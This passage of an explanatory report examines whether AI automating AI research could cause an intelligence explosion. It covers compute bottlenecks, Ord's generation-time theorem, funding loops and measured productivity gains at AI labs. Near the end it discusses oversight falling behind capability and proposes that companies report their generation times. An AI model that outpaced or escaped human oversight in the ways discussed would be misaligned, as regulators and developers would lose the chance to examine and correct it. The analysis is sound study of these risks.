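|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 100 | none |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 (harmonic mean) | 1.8 | just under 2 | 2 |

Epoch AI has cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. It argued that if AI research were similar, a software explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold.

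Experience so far does little to show which row is right. If AI tools make researchers 1.6 times as productive, Cobb-Douglas gives 1.26 times the output and the harmonic mean gives 1.23. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the effect of such a gain at about 1.2 times, which fits both. The formulas' results will not differ much until labour has grown far more than it has so far.

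### Evidence from AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from how companies responded to changing prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. Using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, 27 company-years in all, the paper estimates an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, a growing AI workforce could keep speeding up research on a fixed stock of chips.

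They then repeated the analysis, assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though each calculation has become cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

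Neither estimate is reliable. Companies don't publish their research compute year by year, so Whitfill and Wu assume it was a third of training compute for every company and every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in that ratio wouldn't matter, because the method depends on changes over time. But if the true ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong because it assumes the number of large experiments was constant. The result is inconclusive, but it shows that the dispute is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

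Experiments take up most of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only a tenth of it on final training runs. The other 90 per cent, often described as spending on experiments, also paid for generating training data and for models that OpenAI never released. The estimate relies on financial documents that OpenAI prepared for investors before the year ended. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies. Final runs took 23 per cent of the spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai.

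Such spending shows that companies value experiments highly. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should roughly equal the percentage by which output rises when a company uses 1 per cent more of that input. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put the compute share of research spending at about two-thirds. Under Cobb-Douglas, ten times the labour would then give only 2.2 times the output instead of 3.2. The large compute share is also why their estimated returns to research fell threefold once they allowed for compute. But a spending share reflects the present mix of people and chips, so we can't tell from it whether research would hit a ceiling with ten thousand times the labour.

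### Algorithms that need scale

Compute may also limit how much a better algorithm helps. An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for this gain by removing innovations from a small model and measuring how much more compute it needed. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other research that the rest added less than another tenfold. Total progress at small scale therefore came to less than a hundredfold.

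Most of the missing progress came from the transformer, which replaced an older network design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the largest models of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

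If this is right, a company that stopped adding chips would see its algorithms improve more slowly than the historical figures suggest. Its researchers might also undervalue an advance as important as the transformer, because a small experiment would show only a fraction of the benefit.

The models in these experiments had at most 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation. Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scales, but they offer a second explanation for it. Companies were getting more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that gave larger gains with more chips. A company with a fixed supply, or an AI system working for it, might instead look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

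### Ways to need less compute

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), presented as a rough research note, gives the fullest reply to the compute objection. He argues that abundant AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, design them better and stop unpromising ones early. They could also learn to predict the behaviour of large models from smaller and smaller tests, and work on improvements that need few experiments, such as better software around a finished model.

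The evidence is mixed on whether improvements found in small experiments carry over to larger models. The changes that Karpathy's agent found also helped a somewhat larger model, but a leading method from the weak-supervisor study produced no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

Davidson's most important point is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of ability, so the threefold reduction that Ho and Whitfill calculated disappears. This holds only if experiments can stay at a fixed level of ability. If they have to keep pace with the largest model, a better algorithm reduces the computing power needed for both in the same proportion, and the company can run no more large experiments than before.

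Davidson doubts that experiments have to keep pace with research effort. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. Algorithmic progress did not slow, as it should have if these experiments were essential, which is good evidence against the most extreme complementarity between research effort and experiments. This evidence is weaker because Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress came from running a few inventions at ever larger scale. Progress of that kind could continue for a while even if researchers were discovering less.

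He also thinks the ceilings in the lower rows of the table are implausibly low. A ceiling of 2 means that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could do no more than double the speed of progress. He adds that estimates from manufacturing measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In one small survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher.

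Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, which he says would make little difference in the early stages of an explosion. But a company that went straight to 20 million AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues think possible, would have roughly ten thousand times its former labour on the first day. Its output would then rise 15-fold at the low end of his range and 100-fold at the high end. Davidson puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year, on existing hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent.

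Ho and Whitfill propose a trial with randomly chosen compute budgets, which could replace some of these guesses with measurements. With equal shares, a team that got a tenth of the usual compute would still produce 32 per cent of the usual output under Cobb-Douglas, but only 18 per cent under the harmonic mean. A short trial might exaggerate the bottleneck, since a team needs time to learn how to work well with fewer chips. Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing algorithms that work in small training runs in large ones, to find out how far small experiments can be trusted. Very few organisations could do this, because the large tests would need as much compute as a leading company's main training run.

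### Growth spurts

Some research tasks may remain beyond AI even if compute is plentiful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a large set of tasks that all have to get done, with AI taking over more of them as it improves. For progress to accelerate in this model, efficiency has to rise fast enough to multiply the AI workforce, or a fixed number of chips will be spread too thinly over the growing number of automated tasks. The share of tasks that only people can do also has to shrink fast enough to keep human labor from limiting progress, but it never has to reach zero.

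Using recent trends, Tadepalli finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of simulations. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of them, which is surprising because much of the debate concerns what AI cannot do. However, the estimate of AI's growing abilities comes from METR's time horizon, and success on METR's well-defined tasks may overstate how fast the human share of real research is shrinking. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, and a shortage of experiments would presumably lower the 49 per cent figure.

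The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect have a similar cause. Suppose training has two steps, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's compute a hundredfold reduces the total by slightly less than half. A second hundredfold cut saves almost nothing. During the first gains, the company might see progress speed up month after month and would have trouble telling this from the start of an explosion. Progress would then stall until AI learned to improve the other step.

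In a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, METR found that AI agents made cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and the returns to spending on them diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, and newer models or a better setup might get further.

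AI does best where checking results takes few resources, so it is likely to help more with making finished models run faster than with designing new networks. Yet the biggest gain that Gundlach and colleagues identified came from a new network design. AI may therefore first speed up parts of research that contributed relatively little to past progress.

### Data and abilities outside AI research

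AI systems could also get much better at AI research without getting much better at anything else, mainly because of differences in the available data. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can instead be trained on their own attempts, which can be checked automatically, and AI research can produce data in much the same way. Biology often can't, because researchers have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover.

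Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports a disagreement about how much a data bottleneck would matter. Davidson expects AI researchers to find learning methods that need far less data. He regards humans as proof that such methods exist, because a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. A system that had learned how to learn could pick up law or medicine from relatively few examples.

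Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist, because people carry the knowledge in their heads or nobody has done the studies yet. He thinks that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, gathering enough recordings would take months, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for AI models, says that building them depends on a small number of experts and that rushing it produces "slop".

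Reed has the stronger case about the next few years, because the delays he describes come from practical work that any company would have to do, while Davidson's argument depends on a discovery that nobody has made. But AI research itself would be speeding up, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a system built only to improve benchmark scores might come across a more efficient way of learning. A narrow acceleration could then broaden suddenly. Current training already seems to produce some of this spillover. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, describes AI as getting better at many tasks together rather than superhuman at a few.

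### Better chips and more factories

If software progress stalls because compute is scarce, more compute can restart it. In the harmonic-mean case, a company with almost unlimited AI labour produces research in direct proportion to its compute. AI could help supply that compute by designing better chips, building more chip factories, or earning the money to buy more chips.

The chip-design loop already runs on a small scale, since Google regularly uses AlphaEvolve in designing its AI chips. Better chips give more computing power for the same money, which lets a company run more AI designers and more experiments. Past returns to research on the graphics chips used in AI look very high, with an *r* of about 5. But those gains also depended on better manufacturing, which AI cannot improve by design work alone. A better design also does not improve the chips a company already owns. New chips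 have to be manufactured and installed in a data centre, which usually takes years.

In the chip-production loop, AI systems and robots would build and run chip factories. The factories would make chips for more AI systems, which could direct more robots. This loop could continue after chip designs had stopped improving, because it increases the number of chips rather than their quality. It is also the most demanding loop, since it needs robots that can do construction, maintenance and precise factory work. Training data is scarcest for these skills, so a narrow acceleration in AI research might not start this loop.

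80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the slower loops may take five to 20 years, compared with a few months for the software loop. They could still matter a great deal in combination. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of the research in other fields. Better technology raised output, which paid for more research, and the model reached a mathematical singularity within six years. They call the simulation simple, but it shows that several loops can together overcome diminishing returns that would be too strong for any one of them alone.

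### Paying for more compute

The revenue loop needs no new technology. Better models bring in more customers, whose payments buy more chips, which help make better models. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

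Revenue doesn't cover most of this spending yet. Companies rely on investors and lenders who expect future revenue, so the loop can run faster than customers' payments alone would allow, but it can also slow when expectations change. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this worked for Anthropic. A separate company arranged to borrow $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, whose payments will repay the debt. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips are used, agreed to absorb losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders wanted 8.5 per cent interest on the part without Broadcom's support, compared with 5.75 per cent on most of the rest. Other companies borrowed about $15 billion to build five data centres, with Google partly guaranteeing the rent.

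Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion when it announced the programme, and by May 2026 it had passed $47 billion. The Information argues instead that capital is becoming the main bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. In the Anthropic deals, lenders were willing to finance the next step, but most of the lending depended on guarantees from Broadcom and Google, which cannot guarantee unlimited amounts. AI shares have also fallen sharply since August, and a long slump would make further borrowing harder.

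Even a company with enough money may have to wait for capacity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand, which left paying customers with usage limits and outages. Todd notes that the price of renting AI chips, which had historically fallen by about 30 per cent a year, rose by 30 per cent in four months that spring. When prices rise, each dollar of revenue buys less compute, which weakens the loop. A new data centre needs a site with permits and a large power connection. Few sites have both, and local opposition makes them scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

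The leading AI companies can increase their computing power for a while by taking over capacity that others now use. SpaceX already rents some of its data centres to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI compute still goes to other uses, so there is room for more such deals. After that, total supply would have to grow faster. Capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks that speeding up construction further would take dramatic changes in the economy.

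## How long one round of improvement takes

Even a company with unlimited chips and money would have to wait for each improvement. A better model can't help with research until the company has trained, tested and deployed it, and its successor has to go through the same steps. Toby Ord calls the time one cycle takes the generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he shows that progress can reach a mathematical singularity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

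### Progress in steps

Once AI supplies the labour, the Jones equation models progress as a smooth curve, on which even a tiny gain in efficiency immediately adds to research effort. This approximation works well when rounds are very short. For example, in audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long, which people often don't notice. The approximation is less accurate for AI improvement when rounds take months, as some do.

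Suppose a system's ability starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, with time measured in units of three months. If the system improves continuously, its ability reaches infinity after three months. Now suppose it must finish a three-month round before it can use its gains, and each round adds the square of its current ability. Ability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after 15 months. This growth is faster than any exponential, but ability is still finite on every date, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before then and each adds a finite amount.

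In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) get the same result by adding a delay to the Jones equation, so that research labour depends on how good the software was some months earlier. With Chan and colleagues' central estimates and no delay, the singularity comes after about 17 months, but any fixed delay removes it. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of efficiency eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a company whose efficiency had risen a thousandfold would reach a millionfold about six months later and a trillionfold about six months after that.

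Large steps also make the timing harder to predict. In another version of the model, Li and colleagues drop the delay and let improvements arrive at random times. If each improvement adds 1 per cent, there is a 90 per cent chance that the singularity falls between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each one doubles efficiency, that range widens to 10 to 32 months. Li and colleagues offer these figures as illustrations of the mathematics, not forecasts.

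### Ord's theorem

Let *Tₙ* be the length of the *n*th round and *ΔAₙ* the ability gained in it. Ord proves that ability reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if both of these hold:

- *T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …* adds up to a finite number
- *ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + …* grows without limit

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose puzzles involved fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time. The rounds must shorten fast enough that their total length is finite. Rounds of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on add up to two years, but rounds of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months and so on have no finite total, even though each is shorter than the last. The second condition is much easier to meet, because the gains can shrink as long as ability still grows without limit.

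A system that fails one condition cannot make up for it by far exceeding the other. Ord compares two imaginary systems. In the first, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each round multiplies ability *A* by 2 to the power of *A*. This system never reaches a singularity. The second system does reach one, even though its *n*th round is only slightly shorter, at 1/*n*^1.01, and adds just 1/*n* to ability.

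The comparison is also a reason not to care too much about singularities. If the first round takes a year and ability starts at 1, the ability of the system with no singularity is a number more than 600 digits long after about two years. The system with a singularity takes a century to reach infinite ability, and its ability hardly changes for most of that time.

If no round can be shorter than some fixed length, the first condition fails, and no gain per round, however large, can produce a singularity. Growth can still be faster than exponential. In the example that went from 1 to three million, the last round took three months, but ability doubled about every eight days on average during that round. Shrinking doubling times are therefore a sign of faster-than-exponential growth, but a singularity requires the rounds themselves to get shorter.

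### Solomonoff's four years

Ord illustrates the theorem with a simplified version of a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. As in Yudkowsky's argument, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months and so on, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. The table shows what happens if no doubling can take less than three months.

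| Doubling | Length without a floor | Finished after | Length with a floor | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2nd | 12 months | 36 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| 3rd | 6 months | 42 months | 6 months | 42 months |
| 4th | 3 months | 45 months | 3 months | 45 months |
| 5th | 6 weeks | 46.5 months | 3 months | 48 months |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 47.95 months | 3 months | 63 months |
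| 20th | 2 minutes | just under 48 months | 3 months | 93 months |

Without a minimum time per doubling, the twentieth doubling would take two minutes, which would have to include designing, making and installing the new chips. With a three-month minimum, every doubling from the fourth onwards takes three months, so speed grows 16-fold a year, which is ordinary exponential growth, though extremely fast. After ten years, computers would be about 540 million times as fast as at the start, compared with 32 times if every doubling had taken two years.

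In the original model, improvement is continuous and its speed depends on spending. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and would halve faster as AI systems joined the community of computer scientists. If people spend enough each year to buy, at the starting price, machines that match the whole human community, the model reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.

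Solomonoff expected his equations to break down before anything became infinite, but he thought the scientific community could plausibly have grown a hundredfold by then. He also noted that computing had become cheaper only because of radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits, and that people could only have faith that more would follow. His equations allow no time for developing and manufacturing new technologies.

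### Moravec and Kurzweil

The model can reach a singularity even if speed doesn't double every round. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec found that a singularity still occurs if the world's computing power grows only as the square of its knowledge, but that growth is only exponential if computing power grows in direct proportion to knowledge.

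Ord restates this in terms of rounds. If the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, and the first round takes two years, the next takes six months and the one after that less than three. All the rounds together take about 3.3 years. If the *n*th generation is only *n* times as fast, a thousand rounds take 15 years, a million take 29, and the total grows without limit. Speed has to grow only slightly faster than *n* for the total to stay finite, so computers would have to keep improving but not as fast as Moore's law.

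The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate grows exponentially but nothing reaches infinity in finite time. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he assumes that computing power is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together, these assumptions give exponential growth. He then adds the resources that people devote to computing, which have also grown exponentially, and gets double-exponential growth.

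Kurzweil gave two reasons for preferring this model. It fit his reading of the history of computing, in which power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the time he wrote. He also found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) explained to a critic that he had used "singularity" in his title as a metaphor for the event horizon around a black hole, which is difficult to see past.

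Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found a weak step in Kurzweil's derivation, which assumes that resources grow at a fixed exponential rate however much people learn. If better technology also makes the economy richer, and a richer economy buys more computers, the model again produces a singularity. The revenue loop at AI companies provides this kind of feedback.

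Kurzweil's other equation, in which knowledge grows at a rate based on its size times the logarithm of its size, is just as sensitive to small changes. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) showed that squaring the logarithm is enough to restore the singularity. A smooth curve that grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity therefore requires a rather special equation.

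Growth can't reach a singularity in finite time if every round takes a fixed amount of time. In the example that added the square of ability every three months, ability grows roughly as a double exponential, although the smooth version of the same equation has a singularity. Ord therefore considers faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity the default for systems that improve in rounds. This supports Kurzweil's conclusion better than his own argument that knowledge can't be infinite, which only shows that a model must fail somewhere. The need to wait for each round explains why growth would depart from the smooth curve and roughly when.

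### What sets the shortest round

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. How short they could get depends on what each round changes. The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

| What changes | Length of one round | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The software around a finished model | Seconds to hours | The model itself stays the same |
| The model, through a new main training run | Months | Experiments, training and testing |
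| The chips, using existing manufacturing methods | Years | Design, production and installation |
| The method of making chips | Decades | Inventing and building new equipment |

Ord's example of the slowest kind of round is developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technique for printing very fine circuits on chips. The Darwin Gödel Machine was much faster, completing 80 rounds of rewriting its own tools in about two weeks, or roughly four hours a round. Karpathy's experiments took five minutes each, but they weren't full rounds because they didn't improve the agent that ran them.

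The fast and slow loops tend to fail different conditions of the theorem. An agent can redesign its own tools and instructions many times a day, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model doesn't change. New models and new chips offer much larger gains over the long run, but each round takes a long time. A singularity would need a single process with both short rounds and large long-run gains, or a mixture of processes in which the slow ones kept getting faster.

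Training is the obvious step to speed up. A company that doubles algorithmic efficiency can train the same model in half the time, or spend the same time training a better one. If it kept choosing shorter runs and the gains never stopped, the rounds could in principle shrink fast enough for a singularity. Eth and Davidson considered this possibility but, as Ord notes, did not suggest that the gains could continue indefinitely. Adding chips shortens training only up to a point, because training adjusts the weights in a long sequence of steps, each starting from the result of the last.

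As training gets faster, the other steps take up a larger share of each round. Suppose a round consists of six weeks of experiments, 12 weeks of training and four weeks of testing. If AI makes the experiments and training ten times as fast, the round drops from 22 weeks to just under six. If AI makes them a million times as fast, the round still takes about four weeks because testing takes as long as before.

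Testing could also get slower. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving AI, lists rising validation costs among the possible limits on growth and notes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next. METR has begun to run out of tasks long enough to measure the newest models, and longer tasks take more time to run. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three the next day after someone found a sign error. Li and colleagues use this case to distinguish producing a result from checking it and using it.

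Some of this time is a matter of choice. A company could test less, or let a new model start on research before the tests were finished. If people must approve each model, or a law requires a waiting period between models, a round can't be shorter than the approval or waiting period. Physical limits on training and manufacturing are harder to get around, but they may allow much shorter rounds than today's.

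If rounds have a minimum length and each one improves ability by the same proportion, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as ability approaches some ceiling.

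### Fast progress without a singularity

Ord's theorem concerns a process that continues forever, so it is a poor guide to the first few years. In Solomonoff's example, the curves with and without a floor are identical for 45 months. An exponent *p* above 1 in the Jones equation is still evidence of acceleration, even if rounds of fixed length rule out the singularity. An intelligence explosion in the looser sense that Chan and colleagues use does not require a singularity.

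Ord gives the example of an ability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. After a year, ability would have grown about 310-fold. This pattern can continue forever without reaching a singularity, though someone used to the standard equation might think it was approaching one.

A singularity can also be less dramatic than it sounds. If a system goes from 99 to 100 per cent reliability, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, even though it has only stopped making the last few. METR's time horizon is a somewhat similar measure. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test, but the system might still be uncreative or slow to learn.

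Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) discuss a change on this scale in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, under the heading "A century in a decade". Solomonoff asked his readers to imagine an even faster change, in which the inventions and discoveries of the previous hundred years, including relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers, all arrived in a single year. He thought people had coped badly with nuclear energy even with decades to consider it.

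In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible and thinks even a temporary acceleration could be dangerous. AI capabilities might advance faster than safety research and public debate. Bigger jumps between models would leave society fewer chances to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. A company a few months ahead of its rivals would also have a much larger lead in ability. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) doubts that discussions of AI safety should centre on whether an explosion will happen. Ord's concerns give this view some support, because none of these dangers depends on capabilities growing toward infinity.

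Oversight can fall behind even when growth is only exponential. Li and colleagues describe an example where a company moves more and more of its AI workforce from improving its systems to overseeing them, just fast enough to prevent a singularity. If capability and oversight both start at 1, by the time capability has grown 10,000-fold, 99 per cent of the workforce is doing oversight, but oversight has grown only about 140-fold. The example assumes that oversight research has much worse returns than capability research, and nobody has measured whether it does.

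Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for main training runs and for post-training on automatically checked tasks. Regulators would then know how long they have to examine one model before the company uses it to build the next. Falling generation times would not prove that a singularity was coming, because nobody can tell from a few rounds how far the trend will go.

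## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

The feedback loop works only if AI tools speed up real work, and an early randomised trial found that they slowed it down. Between February and June 2025, METR studied 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

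Those tools are long out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer AI tools, ten of the original developers and 47 recruits. This time the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the recruits 4 per cent less. Neither result rules out zero effect, because the confidence interval runs from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the recruits.

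METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the trial tended to lose the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said he avoided anything that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so the time they recorded for a task wasn't a reliable measure of how long it took. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers too. It now considers the data unreliable and is redesigning the study.

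### Why people misjudge the benefit

The developers in the first trial overestimated how much AI sped them up by about 40 percentage points. Inexperience with the tools may explain part of this error, and people who use agents all day may judge better. Even someone who kept a perfect record of the time saved could overstate the benefit, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do.

Suppose a researcher spends seven hours on ordinary work without AI and one hour having an agent build a dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand. The same work would have taken 17 hours without AI, so the researcher can truthfully report working about twice as fast. But if the dashboard is worth only as much as one more hour of ordinary work, the researcher has produced no more value than in a day without AI.

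METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about the speed and value of their work with AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median estimates of the increase in value were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain in value.

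The survey is a rough guide at best, because only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. But it shows that the wording of a question can halve the answer. A productivity figure from an AI company is hard to interpret without knowing whether it measures speed or value, and whether it covers work that people would have done anyway.

### What the companies report

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The amount of code merged per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 engineers merged about eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

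Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would presumably not have had an engineer work on them for that long. The extra code also has to go through review, and human reviewers have become a bottleneck.

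Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI at all. The question asked about projects people would have been working on regardless, which should reduce the dashboard problem. Respondents could still misjudge their own output, and Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Cunningham and colleagues relied on this poll to estimate that each ECI point adds about 9 per cent to output, well under the 15 per cent they think the loop requires.

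According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a true fourfold gain means Anthropic would do equally well if it lost all its AI tools but its technical staff could do four hours of meetings, thinking and keyboard work in every hour. The post's author considers this very unlikely. There was also a recent reason to distrust Anthropic's surveys. METR's (2026) review of the company's February 2026 risk report found that an earlier staff survey was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

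The same quantity can also be estimated from code output. Thomas Kwa of METR, in a note that some of his colleagues disagree with, assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, eight times the code then gives the square root of eight, or about 2.8, times the research output per person. Kwa (2026) shows that this estimate hardly changes if code and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other, because the ease of substitution also changes how much more productive coding must have become, and the two effects nearly cancel. If substitution is hard, researchers move their time away from coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding far more productive to produce eight times the code. If it is easy, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller gain per hour explains the same rise.

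The quality of the code matters more. Developers in METR's first trial seem to have written about 1.8 times as much code with AI for the same work, though the data are limited. Correcting for that, and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code, reduces the estimated gain to about 2. Kwa's final estimate is roughly 2.5. Anthropic's staff reported a much larger gain for themselves, but 2.5 is still a large effect, given that AI tools had made programmers slower a year earlier.

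OpenAI published internal data in September 2026, which 机器之心 reported in Chinese in *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026). By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a human researcher worked. Before June, they had run for less time than the humans worked. The median researcher used about $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. An agent's workday isn't equivalent to a person's, because agents can launch further agents whose running time also counts, and an agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that succeeds.

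OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI described research as "meaningfully" faster, but expected overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments because research has many other bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and judge the results. A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), sorts the company's measures into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs include an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which comes closer than a count of agent hours to measuring whether the models are improving faster.

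Google DeepMind also tracks an index of this kind, and in October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra compute and organisational investment.

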